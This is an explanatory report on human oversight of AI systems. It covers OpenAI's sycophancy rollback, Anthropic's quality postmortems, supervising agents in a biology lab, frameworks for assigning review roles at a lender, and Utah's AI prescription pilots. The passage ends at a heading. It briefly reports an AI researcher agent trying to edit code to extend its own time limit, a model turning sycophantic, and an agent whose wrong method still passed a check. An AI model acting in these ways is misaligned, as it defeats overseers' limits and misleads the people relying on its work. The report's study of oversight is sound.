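OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how developers combined several changes before the launch that had each looked beneficial separately. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

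The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to launch the update.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. People tend to like agreeable answers, so user approval could rise because of the fault the testers had sensed. Training and testing both relied on users' ratings, so testing repeated the mistake made in training.

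The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. This order seems sensible, because changing the instructions could reduce the harm while the company prepared the rollback.

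OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. It's hard to know how well that will work, because the company doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If this is common, the policy will block many good launches. A less disruptive response would be to investigate vague complaints by asking the testers for examples, writing a test based on them, and running it before deciding.

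### Three bugs at once at Anthropic

Later in 2025, Anthropic had the opposite problem, because users complained for weeks before its engineers found anything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September:

- From 5 August, the company's software sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic then made it much worse, and at the peak on 31 August it affected 16%.
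- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.
- New code released at about the same time exposed a hidden fault in other software, which sometimes made the model drop the most likely next word. A temporary fix from the previous December had been masking the fault, and engineers had removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

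The routing fault affected users unevenly, which an average did not show. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. Some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic's usual evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small changes in error rate are also hard to detect. If half of the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had received a bad answer, an error rate of 2% would have risen to 2.4%, and detecting that increase through random checks takes about 10,000 cases. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Those controls protect users, so an owner who wants both privacy and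 early detection will need better automatic tests.

The company fixed the routing and rolled back the other changes. These included the new code for Sonnet 4, although the company could not reproduce the fault there. Rolling back without reproducing a fault is reasonable when an old version is available and using it has few drawbacks. The company also promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the live system.

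Despite these measures, three changes to Claude Code and related products made the agent worse again between March and April 2026, and Anthropic again found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation at first. One change was the reduced reasoning described earlier, which lasted until 7 April. Another was an instruction to keep answers short. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it hadn't been open with users, and pointed to its published account of the causes.

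The remaining fault affected the agent's memory. Engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again at every later step, so the agent had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests.

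### What to measure when the system is an agent

An agent plans a task and carries it out in many steps, so a fault can affect its work long before it spoils a final answer. An owner who checks only finished outputs will discover the fault late, or perhaps never.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do routine scientific work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the error only when they reconstructed the agent's steps.

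For an agent, then, the owner should measure at least these things as well as results:

- the tools and data it used, and whether it had permission to use them
- the intermediate results at the points where the method matters
- the time and money it spent, and whether it tried to change its own limits
- how often people interrupted it, corrected it or undid its work

Agents sometimes try to change their limits. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI in which an automated researcher ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

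They divide agent supervision into auditing after a task, monitoring during it, and steering before it starts. Auditing is the most familiar, but the records are often too long to use. In one study they describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. A lender with 1,000 agent tasks a day would need 500 hours to read each day's logs if they were all that long. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

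Monitoring adds a time limit, because the supervisor must understand a problem before the agent moves on. A scientist in the laboratory, whom the report calls Ryo, used a simple plot to check a task about how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on the plot should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong. The check takes a few seconds and doesn't require reading code, but it misses some errors. For example, if the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one without adjusting for the difference, every label shifts by one video frame and the plot still looks fine.

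Steering means setting permissions, budgets and instructions in advance. The researchers disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. When they were brief, the agent chose its own method, sometimes badly. Writing detailed instructions required the scientist to foresee most of the problems, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the task. In one small experiment, detailed instructions improved the agent's results slightly but made it more expensive to run.

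Passi and Singh draw a serious objection from this to relying on a human supervisor. Developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval requests, which let a person intervene, but do much less to help that person understand what the agent is doing. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. The supervisor then gets the blame for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing.

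Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory that was testing agents, not from a company that depends on them, and it mostly concerns people who supervise single tasks. A system owner has some advantages over them. The owner doesn't need to understand every run, and can have software apply a check like Ryo's to every run and choose a few at random for a full audit. In the fruit-fly task, software could count the averages in the intermediate file and fail the run if there were 20 flies but only one average, whatever the final answer.

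The objection applies fully when the owner doesn't control the system. A lender that rents a model from a supplier may not know when the supplier updates it, and can't inspect records that the supplier keeps to itself. Passi and Singh recommend that, before adopting an agent, organisations require access to the records of any incident and the right to an independent assessment. They also want organisations to name the people who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or order it to repeat a task. The lender could also require advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version until it finishes its own tests.

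## Choosing the arrangement for each step of a workflow

The lender could use any of the three arrangements at many steps of a loan application. People have proposed at least four rules for choosing among them, and these rules can lead to different choices even for a step as simple as refusing an applicant whose recorded income is below the policy's minimum.

| Rule | What it depends on | Answer for this refusal |
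|---|---|---|
| Role | Who the person is and what they judge | A compliance reviewer applies a written rule, so the software prepares the case and waits |
| Risk and reversibility | How much harm a mistake does, and whether anyone can undo it | The applicant could lose a house purchase, so a person must decide first |
| Relative strengths | What people and machines each do better | Comparing a number with a limit is routine, so the software can refuse alone |
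| Purpose | Why the lender wants a person there | Someone who is there to catch wrong incomes needs the payslips, while someone who is there to explain the refusal needs the reasons |

### Role and risk

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by its user's role and choose the arrangement on that basis. Other researchers sort overseers by what they know. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which one person monitors a system's technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals evaluate individual outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between domain experts and people trained to detect AI failures. Both distinctions resemble the split between the lender's underwriter and its model owner, but neither has a counterpart to the compliance reviewer.

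Governance frameworks for AI agents often start from risk instead. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework assesses an agent's risk using factors such as what it can do, whether its actions are reversible and how much it decides by itself. It recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, so an agent might work alone until it needs to delete a database or make a payment above a set amount. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale.

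*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) combines the two rules by using Feng and colleagues' five user roles to measure an agent's autonomy and calling for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

The marketing newsletter chiefmartec offers a useful breakdown of risk, but no evidence that its advice works. It recommends more effort where the answer is uncertain, more expertise where the consequences are serious, and more distance between the person and the action where mistakes are easy to reverse. A $500 loan to someone with a puzzling income is uncertain, but it doesn't justify half an hour of an underwriter's time. A large mortgage for someone with a steady salary may look simple but still warrant an experienced reviewer.

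Choosing by risk is difficult partly because somebody has to know in advance which actions are risky. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent should recognise a consequential action that its user never specified. They also ask how to stop approvals from becoming meaningless. The lender can use risk to decide that a person should approve a refusal, but not to decide what that person should see on the screen.

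### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what humans and machines each do better in air traffic control. He judged machines better at repetitive and routine tasks, and people better at improvising. The approach became known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The US Department of Defense published its own adaptation in 1987, which listed people as better at reacting to unlikely events.

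*Humans in the Loop*, by the US law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), accepts that there is some truth in such lists but calls the approach a trap. A lawmaker sees that an algorithm is inflexible, adds a person for flexibility, and expects the best of both. But the person and the algorithm affect each other, and the combination can have the weaknesses of both. The person can slow the algorithm down and make its results less consistent through prejudice, while the algorithm's speed can leave the person no time to consider what makes a case unusual.

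Automation also changes the person's job. Once software does the routine work, the person has to watch for rare failures, and people are bad at staying alert for those. Dividing work according to human strengths can therefore leave someone with a task that people do poorly.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, which then partly melted. But the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. The fault lay in the information that passed between the staff and the machines, so a list of what people and machines do well wouldn't have exposed it.

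Such lists also go out of date. Crootof and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced AI fails quickly when a task changes slightly. That is much less true of recent language models, which can outscore doctors on written cases they haven't seen before.

The three-way match is open to some of the same criticism, because it divides work by strengths, leaving unwritten knowledge to experts and paperwork to software. But it also specifies how the two interact, such as what the underwriter sees first and where the software stops for the reviewer. The lender can find out whether that interaction works only by measuring the errors that people and software make together. If the lender tested the model alone and assumed that the underwriter would improve on its results, it would be making the mistake that Crootof and colleagues describe.

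### Nine purposes for a person

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to first ask what purpose the person serves. They list nine purposes, which can overlap, and don't consider the list exhaustive. The examples from the lender are invented.

| Purpose | What the person does | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes errors, allows for unusual circumstances and counters bias | An underwriter notices that parental leave explains a low income |
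| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | The model owner stops a model that pays out loans nobody requested |
| Justification | Gives reasons for a decision | A reviewer explains which clause led to a refusal |
| Dignity | Treats the person affected as more than a set of data | A refused applicant can put their side to a member of staff |
| Accountability | Bears responsibility for the outcome | A named underwriter answers for a loan |
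| Stand-in | Serves as a sign that someone has done something about the risks | The lender advertises that "our staff oversee our AI" |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Large payments wait until someone releases them |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | An agreement with staff reserves some loans for underwriters |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Branch staff enter a customer's details and explain the result |

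The purpose of involving a person in a step determines what power they need. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame may just need to be present. This is a good reason to require organisations to state the person's purpose before anything goes wrong.

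People may also disguise one purpose as another. Crootof and colleagues point out that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they are needed to correct errors. If the lender reserves large loans for underwriters because they catch mistakes, it can count the mistakes they catch. That count is irrelevant if the purpose is to protect jobs, and a better model won't settle whether underwriters should keep those loans.

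Even when the purpose is clear, adding a person may achieve only part of it. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of accusations in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not explain the whole difference. Even with reviewers, a process in which 44% of accusations are wrong isn't fit to use.

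The purpose of oversight is more useful for checking an arrangement than for choosing one, because different arrangements can share a purpose. Expert support and decision preparation can both correct errors, for example. But if a lender wants its reviewers to correct errors and has given them no way to change the outcome, it will notice the mistake as soon as it writes the purpose down.

### Objections to starting from the role

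Job titles describe how a company divided its work before it had AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that the more automated a system is, the more supervisory the person's role has to be. If the arrangement partly creates the role, choosing the arrangement based on the role is circular.

In the MIT report *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe, for example, how doctors and nurses at the hospital network Mass General Brigham tried a tool that drafted replies to patients' messages. They kept their job titles, but for that step they had become editors of the tool's drafts.

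The lender can avoid this circular reasoning by classifying each step without regard to who does it now. If a written rule settles a step, it belongs to a policy reviewer, even if an underwriter has always done it. This makes the role-first rule workable but also changes it, because "role" becomes shorthand for facts about the step, such as whether a written standard exists and where errors in the step show up.

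Another objection is that one person often has several roles. At a small credit union, the same employee might assess unusual applications, check documents against policy and answer for the model's performance. A single way of working with the AI won't suit all three. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) lets the same person or AI have different levels of autonomy, depending on the circumstances and the authority a task needs. Gaube and colleagues' framework also lets one person fill several roles.

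So oversight can still match the role when one person holds several roles, if the software changes how it works from step to step. But better software won't solve the problem of people checking their own work. The credit union's employee would be auditing loans they had approved as an underwriter. An outside auditor could recheck a few of those loans each month, which would cost much less than hiring a second person.

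Oversight should depend partly on the stakes, but decisions with equal stakes can need different kinds of help from the software. The objection that stakes matter more than roles is the hardest to answer, because an underwriter may handle both a $1,000 loan and a $400,000 mortgage, and it makes little sense to give both the same oversight. Yet suppose two applicants each want a $400,000 mortgage. If one application lacks a tax return, the person deciding needs the relevant clause and a list of what is missing. If the other applicant's income comes from a business that is about to change hands, the person deciding needs to investigate, and a ready-made answer may get in the way.

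Risk should therefore determine whether a person must decide before anything takes effect, and how much time the decision deserves. The role can then determine what the software does for that person. A lender that started from roles instead might prepare hundreds of careful files for decisions that were safe to automate. It might also let a model pay out very large loans without human review because the payment system belonged to the model owner.

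### Five questions about each step

The lender can combine the rules by asking the same questions about every step.

1. **Is there a written standard?** If a written rule settles the step, software can apply it or prepare the case for a reviewer. If no rule does, the step needs an expert, and the AI should support that expert's judgement.
2. **Does an error show in a single case?** A person reading one file can notice a missing document. They can't notice that approvals have fallen by 5%, so that kind of error needs an owner who watches all the cases together.
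3. **Can anyone undo it?** If a mistake is serious and hard to reverse, a person should decide before the step takes effect. "Undo" has to include the consequences for the applicant as well as the entry in the lender's database.
4. **How many cases are there?** The lender should multiply the number of cases by the time that a proper check takes, and compare the result with the hours its staff have.
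5. **Who has the authority?** The person responsible for a step must be able to refuse a case, send it back, change the system or stop it, depending on the step.

The answer to the question about authority should specify which kind each person has. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* separates the authority to carry out a task from the authority to divide it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and AI work together. The lender's reviewers need the authority to decide a case. If they find that the software keeps preparing cases badly, someone else needs the authority to change the arrangement.

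The answers can conflict. A step may be irreversible and have far more cases than staff can check. The lender then has to hire people, reduce the number of cases or make the step reversible. Making the step reversible is often the cheapest option. For example, if the lender waits until the next morning to pay out approved loans, it can still stop a mistaken payment that evening.

The lender should also write down how well it expects people to perform, such as the share of wrong proposals that reviewers will catch. Crootof and colleagues describe US railway rules that ask designers of complex systems to document their assumptions about human performance, so that others can later compare them with experience. Without this record, the lender can't easily tell whether it chose the wrong arrangement or its circumstances changed.

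Here is how the questions might turn out for five of the lender's steps.

| Step | Written standard? | Where errors show | Reversible? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading income from payslips | Yes | In the file, if someone compares the two figures | Yes, before a decision | Supervised operation |
| Approving an application that clearly meets every condition | Yes | Mostly across many cases | Yes, until the lender pays | Supervised operation |
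| Deciding an application that may break a rule | Yes | In the file | Often not, if the lender refuses it | Decision preparation |
| Judging an unusual income | No | In the applicant's circumstances, which may not be in the file | Often not | Expert support |
| Changing the model's approval threshold | Only in part | Across many cases | Only for later applicants | The model owner decides, with the AI supplying evidence |

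The last row doesn't fit the three-way match neatly. The model owner usually supervises, but changing the threshold is a single decision that needs expert judgement, so for this step the owner should get the same support as an expert.

### A day at the lender

Suppose the lender uses these questions to sort its 1,000 daily applications. The figures are invented, and they assume a stronger group of applicants than the earlier examples, in which the lender approved only about 600.

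The software approves 700 applications that clearly meet the policy, and staff audit 50 of them, chosen at random. It prepares another 220 for policy reviewers, who need six minutes per case. The other 80 go to underwriters, who need 30 minutes per case.

- Policy reviewers: 220 × 6 minutes = 1,320 minutes, or 22 hours
- Underwriters: 80 × 30 minutes = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours

If each person can do six hours of careful work a day, the lender needs four reviewers and seven underwriters. The audits add five hours a day if they also take six minutes each. If the reviewers do them, their total rises to 27 hours and the lender needs a fifth reviewer. The reviewers and underwriters then work a combined 67 hours a day, about half of the 133 hours needed to spend eight minutes on every application.

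Underwriters get 8% of the applications but account for about 60% of the hours, so a manager who wants to save money will look at them first. Moving ten cases a day from underwriters to reviewers saves four hours, or $24 a case at $60 an hour. If a wrong decision costs $2,000, the move loses money once it causes more than 1.2 additional errors per 100 cases ($24 ÷ $2,000). The lender can estimate the number of additional errors by sending some cases to both groups before it makes the change.

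Sorting the applications can also go wrong, and the 50 daily audits are the main protection against that. If 2% of the 700 approvals should have gone to a person, there are 14 such cases a day, and the auditors will see one on average. The audits will miss most individual mistakes, but they let the model owner track how common mistakes are. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% still takes about 480 cases, which is now about ten working days.

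Reviewers and underwriters must also report what they find to the model owner. A useful record contains the software's proposal, the person's decision and one of a few standard reasons, such as "wrong fact", "rule misapplied", "information not in the file" or "policy doesn't cover this". The owner can count these reasons each day. An escalation should reach the owner at once if the same fault could affect other applicants. Gaube and colleagues' framework also lets someone who checks single outputs flag a risk they can't deal with themselves to the people who oversee the whole system.

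The late freelance earnings show why the owner needs more than the override count. The 30 affected applicants now go to policy reviewers, because the software can't refuse anyone. The reviewers see incomes below the minimum and agree with the proposed refusals, so the number of overrides doesn't change. But their queue grows from 220 cases to 250, and chance usually moves it by only about 13 (√(1,000 × 0.22 × 0.78)), so the owner has a reason to investigate. If one freelancer then sends in a recent invoice and the reviewer escalates the case, the owner also has a good idea of the cause.

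### Overrides as evidence about the model

The override rate differs from the model's error rate because it leaves out mistakes that reviewers accept. The table compares two models that each propose decisions in 220 cases a day. For both models, reviewers wrongly overturn 2% of the correct proposals.

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Wrong proposals | 11 | 22 |
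| Share of wrong proposals that reviewers overturn | 40% | 20% |
| Justified overrides | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Mistaken overrides | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Total overrides | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Errors that get through | 6.6 | 17.6 |

The worse model makes twice as many errors but gets slightly fewer overrides. This could happen if its mistakes are more persuasive, or if the reviewers have become used to agreeing. Reviewers are wrong in nearly half of the overrides, so retraining the model to match the overrides would teach it some of those mistakes.

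Overrides can still help show how carefully reviewers are checking. IMDA recommends monitoring override rates and response times to guard against automation bias. If a reviewer overrides nothing for a month and spends ten seconds on each case, the owner should suspect that the reviewer isn't checking, even if the model is good.

To measure the model, the owner needs some decisions that the model hasn't influenced. The lender could hide the proposal in 20 of the 220 cases each day and compare the two answers afterwards. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, reviewers deciding alone are wrong 4% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. They will disagree with the better model in 8.6% of cases (5% × 96% + 95% × 4%) and with the worse one in 13.2%. Telling those rates apart takes about 330 cases, or a little over three weeks.

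A specialist should settle the disagreements, because some of them are the reviewers' own mistakes. Even then, the result provides no evidence about the 700 clear approvals, so the owner has to judge those from the audits.

### Responsibility without power

The worst mismatch is making someone responsible for a step they can't control. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the person nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

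Crootof and colleagues describe how the US destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The destroyer's new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain had put it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let control of the steering pass between crew members without their noticing. The screen showed which station had control, but in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences.

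A lender can create the same position by accident. Suppose it gives reviewers one minute for each refusal and no way to send a case back. If an applicant complains, the record contains the name of the reviewer who clicked "refuse", but not the manager who set the pace or the team that designed the screen. To fix this, the lender would have to give the reviewer more time and more options, or assign responsibility to someone who already has them.

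Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how a lack of choice affects overseers' sense of responsibility. In their study, 274 participants watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six displayed actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI greyed out the actions it rated unsafe, leaving four, two or only one available. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

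Participants left with one option felt less morally responsible than those who had two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. Participants with two options and those with six did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. This suggests that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a real choice remains. Being able to reject every option didn't seem to count as a real choice, since participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions and it couldn't save the drone.

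Accuracy improved only for the group with a single option, and it is unclear what the person added. In the first nine videos, the simulated AI always left the correct action available, so a participant with one option had almost no way to choose wrongly. If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and the person has no alternative, all of its mistakes go through.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much others blamed them. Participants weren't trained drone operators, and nothing real was at risk. Still, the result makes the crumple zone look worse, because a reviewer with no real choice may feel less responsible and take less care but will still be answerable for the decision according to the lender's records.

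Several people may also have power without any of them taking responsibility. In the hiring case from Gaube and colleagues, described earlier, two formally designated overseers could each rely on the other to act. Everyone with an oversight role decides for themselves when to intervene, and the hiring manager has many applicants and little time.

Gaube and colleagues found this weakness by filling in their own template, not by observing a failure at a real company. They note a similar danger in air traffic control, where it may be unclear whether a controller or the controller's supervisor should act. Suppose one overseer catches 60% of errors. Two who work independently and just as carefully would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 35%, together they would catch 58% (1 − 0.65²), slightly less than one careful overseer.

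A second overseer therefore helps only if each of the two still catches more than about 37%. The company in the hiring case could make that more likely by assigning each kind of problem to one named person and setting a threshold at which that person must act. For example, the manager might have to ignore the AI's score and assess the applicant directly whenever the software gets more than 15% of the words in an interview wrong.

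### Company experiments with generative AI

Armstrong and Shah offer a view of how large companies have actually divided such work. Between 2023 and 2025, their group interviewed AI leaders at more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing, and held meetings with representatives of more than 50. They found companies using generative AI for three common problems:

- **The bottleneck problem.** Skilled people spend too much time on nearly routine tasks. The draft replies to patients at Mass General Brigham are an example.
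- **The cafeteria problem.** Someone has to combine knowledge from many experts, and used to look for those experts in the cafeteria. The investment firm MFS wanted AI to draft proposals for new clients from material that its experts had already approved.
- **The learning curve problem.** Newcomers take a long time to become competent. Manufacturers wanted AI to help inexperienced technicians to repair machines by drawing on the manuals.

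Bottlenecks and learning curves are problems with tasks rather than jobs, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that they need different designs. A tool for a bottleneck should quickly answer nearly routine questions, working with a person who knows how to sort them. A tool for a learning curve should involve the person more, because the questions are harder and the answers are only suggestions.

Bottleneck tools usually fit decision preparation. So do cafeteria tools, but only if the reviewer knows the subject well. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb hoped to cut the time needed to prepare a new drug application from about six months to three or four by having AI draft parts of it. According to Armstrong and Shah, a newcomer couldn't safely use such a tool because they couldn't check the result. The company needed experts to review the drafts, even though the work was largely paperwork.

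The learning curve problem shows a gap in the three-way match, because expert support assumes knowledge that a new underwriter doesn't yet have. A commercial property company found something similar when it tested a tool on its best brokers. Their experience and contacts meant they needed different things from the software than less experienced brokers did, so the company began to consider separate tools for different types of user. Experience may therefore matter as much as role when the lender decides how much explanation to give and how far to trust someone's override.

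A step can also be split between kinds of software. One technology company used a language model to work out what a customer was asking, then had a simpler program send a fixed reply to that type of question. The company wanted flexibility in interpreting questions but not in answering them. The lender could do the same when asking for missing documents, since a badly worded message might sound like a refusal.

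Most of this evidence comes from managers at large, established companies rather than from the staff whose work had changed. Google's Digital Future Initiative was one of the study's two funders. The study is useful for seeing what companies tried and why, but it doesn't measure whether any arrangement made decisions more accurate.

It also doesn't test role matching directly. Neither do the trials of AI for doctors in Nairobi or for breast screening, which compared expert support with existing practice. Google's g-AMIE trial came closer, because it put experienced doctors in something like a policy reviewer's position, but it didn't compare that arrangement with expert support for the same doctors.

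The lender could test this directly by randomly assigning each underwriter and compliance reviewer to either expert support or decision preparation, using cases with known right answers. If matching the arrangement to the role works, underwriters should make fewer errors with expert support, and compliance reviewers should make fewer with decision preparation. If both groups do better with the same arrangement, the lender could use it for everyone, regardless of role.

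## Moving from reviewing every case to checking samples

An oversight arrangement that suits a step today may be wasteful a year later. Suppose the lender's compliance reviewers have spent months agreeing with nearly everything the software proposes for loans under $5,000. Someone will suggest letting the software decide those loans while a reviewer checks one in ten. The step would then move from decision preparation to supervised operation, which would change the reviewer's job even though the files on the screen look the same.

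The move usually goes through three stages:

1. **Review before the decision takes effect.** The reviewer reads every case and can stop a mistake before it reaches anyone.
2. **Review of every case afterwards.** The software acts first. The reviewer still judges each case but can only limit the damage, for example by phoning a borrower before the money is spent.
3. **Review of a sample.** Nobody reads most cases.

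When reviewers check only a sample of cases, a mistake matters mainly as evidence about the cases nobody read. A reviewer who checks one loan in ten and finds a mistake should expect about nine more like it among the unread loans. When reviewers checked every loan, they could correct the mistake and move on. Now they also have to find out how common it is, and they need the authority to pause the software if it is too common. The reviewer is then acting as a system owner or working for one.

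### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah has written these stages into agreements with companies whose AI prescribes drugs. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the licensing regulator can together suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. Doctronic was the first company to use AI for prescriptions under such an agreement, and its service opened in January 2026. It renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, most of them for chronic conditions.

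A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. The AI then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors would review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy. They would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since tightened the first stage by requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medications, and the office must still approve the move to the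 next stage.

Accounts differ on what follows the 250 renewals in each drug class. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026) describes moving straight to a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts a 10% sample in the second phase, but the state told its medical licensing board in April that doctors in that phase would review prescriptions soon after they were issued.

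TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

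For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's action | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends renewal | Agrees | 655 |
| Recommends renewal | Wants more information | 65 |
| Escalates | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalates | Overcautious | 87 |

The 65 renewals that the first doctor queried matter most for the decision to loosen review, because they would go out if the AI acted alone. A second doctor reviewed them and mostly agreed with the AI. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests in which neither did. But the second doctor saw only the queried cases, so the second review could only raise the agreement figure. It would have been a fairer test if the second doctor had also reviewed some of the 655 renewals that the first doctor agreed with.

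The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

The pilot had no reported serious safety incidents in its first three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence for removing the doctor, because a doctor had to authorise every renewal. The office also reported that outside testers had found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. A random sample of ordinary renewals would be unlikely to reveal such weaknesses.

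Sampling would save doctors a lot of work, though they would still handle the escalated cases. With a 10% sample, they would review about 352 of every 1,000 requests (280 escalations and 72 sampled renewals). If Doctronic also eliminated the 87 overcautious escalations, the number would fall to about 274. Making the AI less cautious would therefore save more reviews than halving the sample, which would save only 36.

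Doctronic was still in its first phase in August 2026, so these figures all come from the period of full review.

### Acne prescriptions from Nolla Health

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI issues first prescriptions as well as renewals. An adult with mild or moderate acne scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the software chooses from a short list of creams and gels. Under rules that Utah calls hard stops, it must refuse or escalate some patients, including anyone who is pregnant.

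Two doctors review every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). For the next 400 patients, the AI prescribes and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). After the 500th patient, doctors check only a sample.

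ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that this sample will be weekly and that the middle stage alone will have 500 patients, but the state and HealthDay both describe a monthly check of at least 10%. The interval matters because a fault that begins the day after a monthly check can continue for four weeks before anyone looks.

Nolla opened on 5 October 2026, and coverage in early November included no results from the pilot. Before the launch, the company claimed that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

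Utah also has an agreement with Legion, which renews psychiatric medicines. The three companies face quite different tests.

| Company | Reviewed beforehand | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% on the next 1,000 |
| Nolla | 100 patients | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

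The figures for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fail both numerical tests, and its 97% after a second opinion would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. A result of 91% is much harder to judge fairly when nobody has set the pass mark beforehand. The company will argue that the number is good enough, and a regulator that wants the pilot to succeed may agree.

### What 250 clean cases prove

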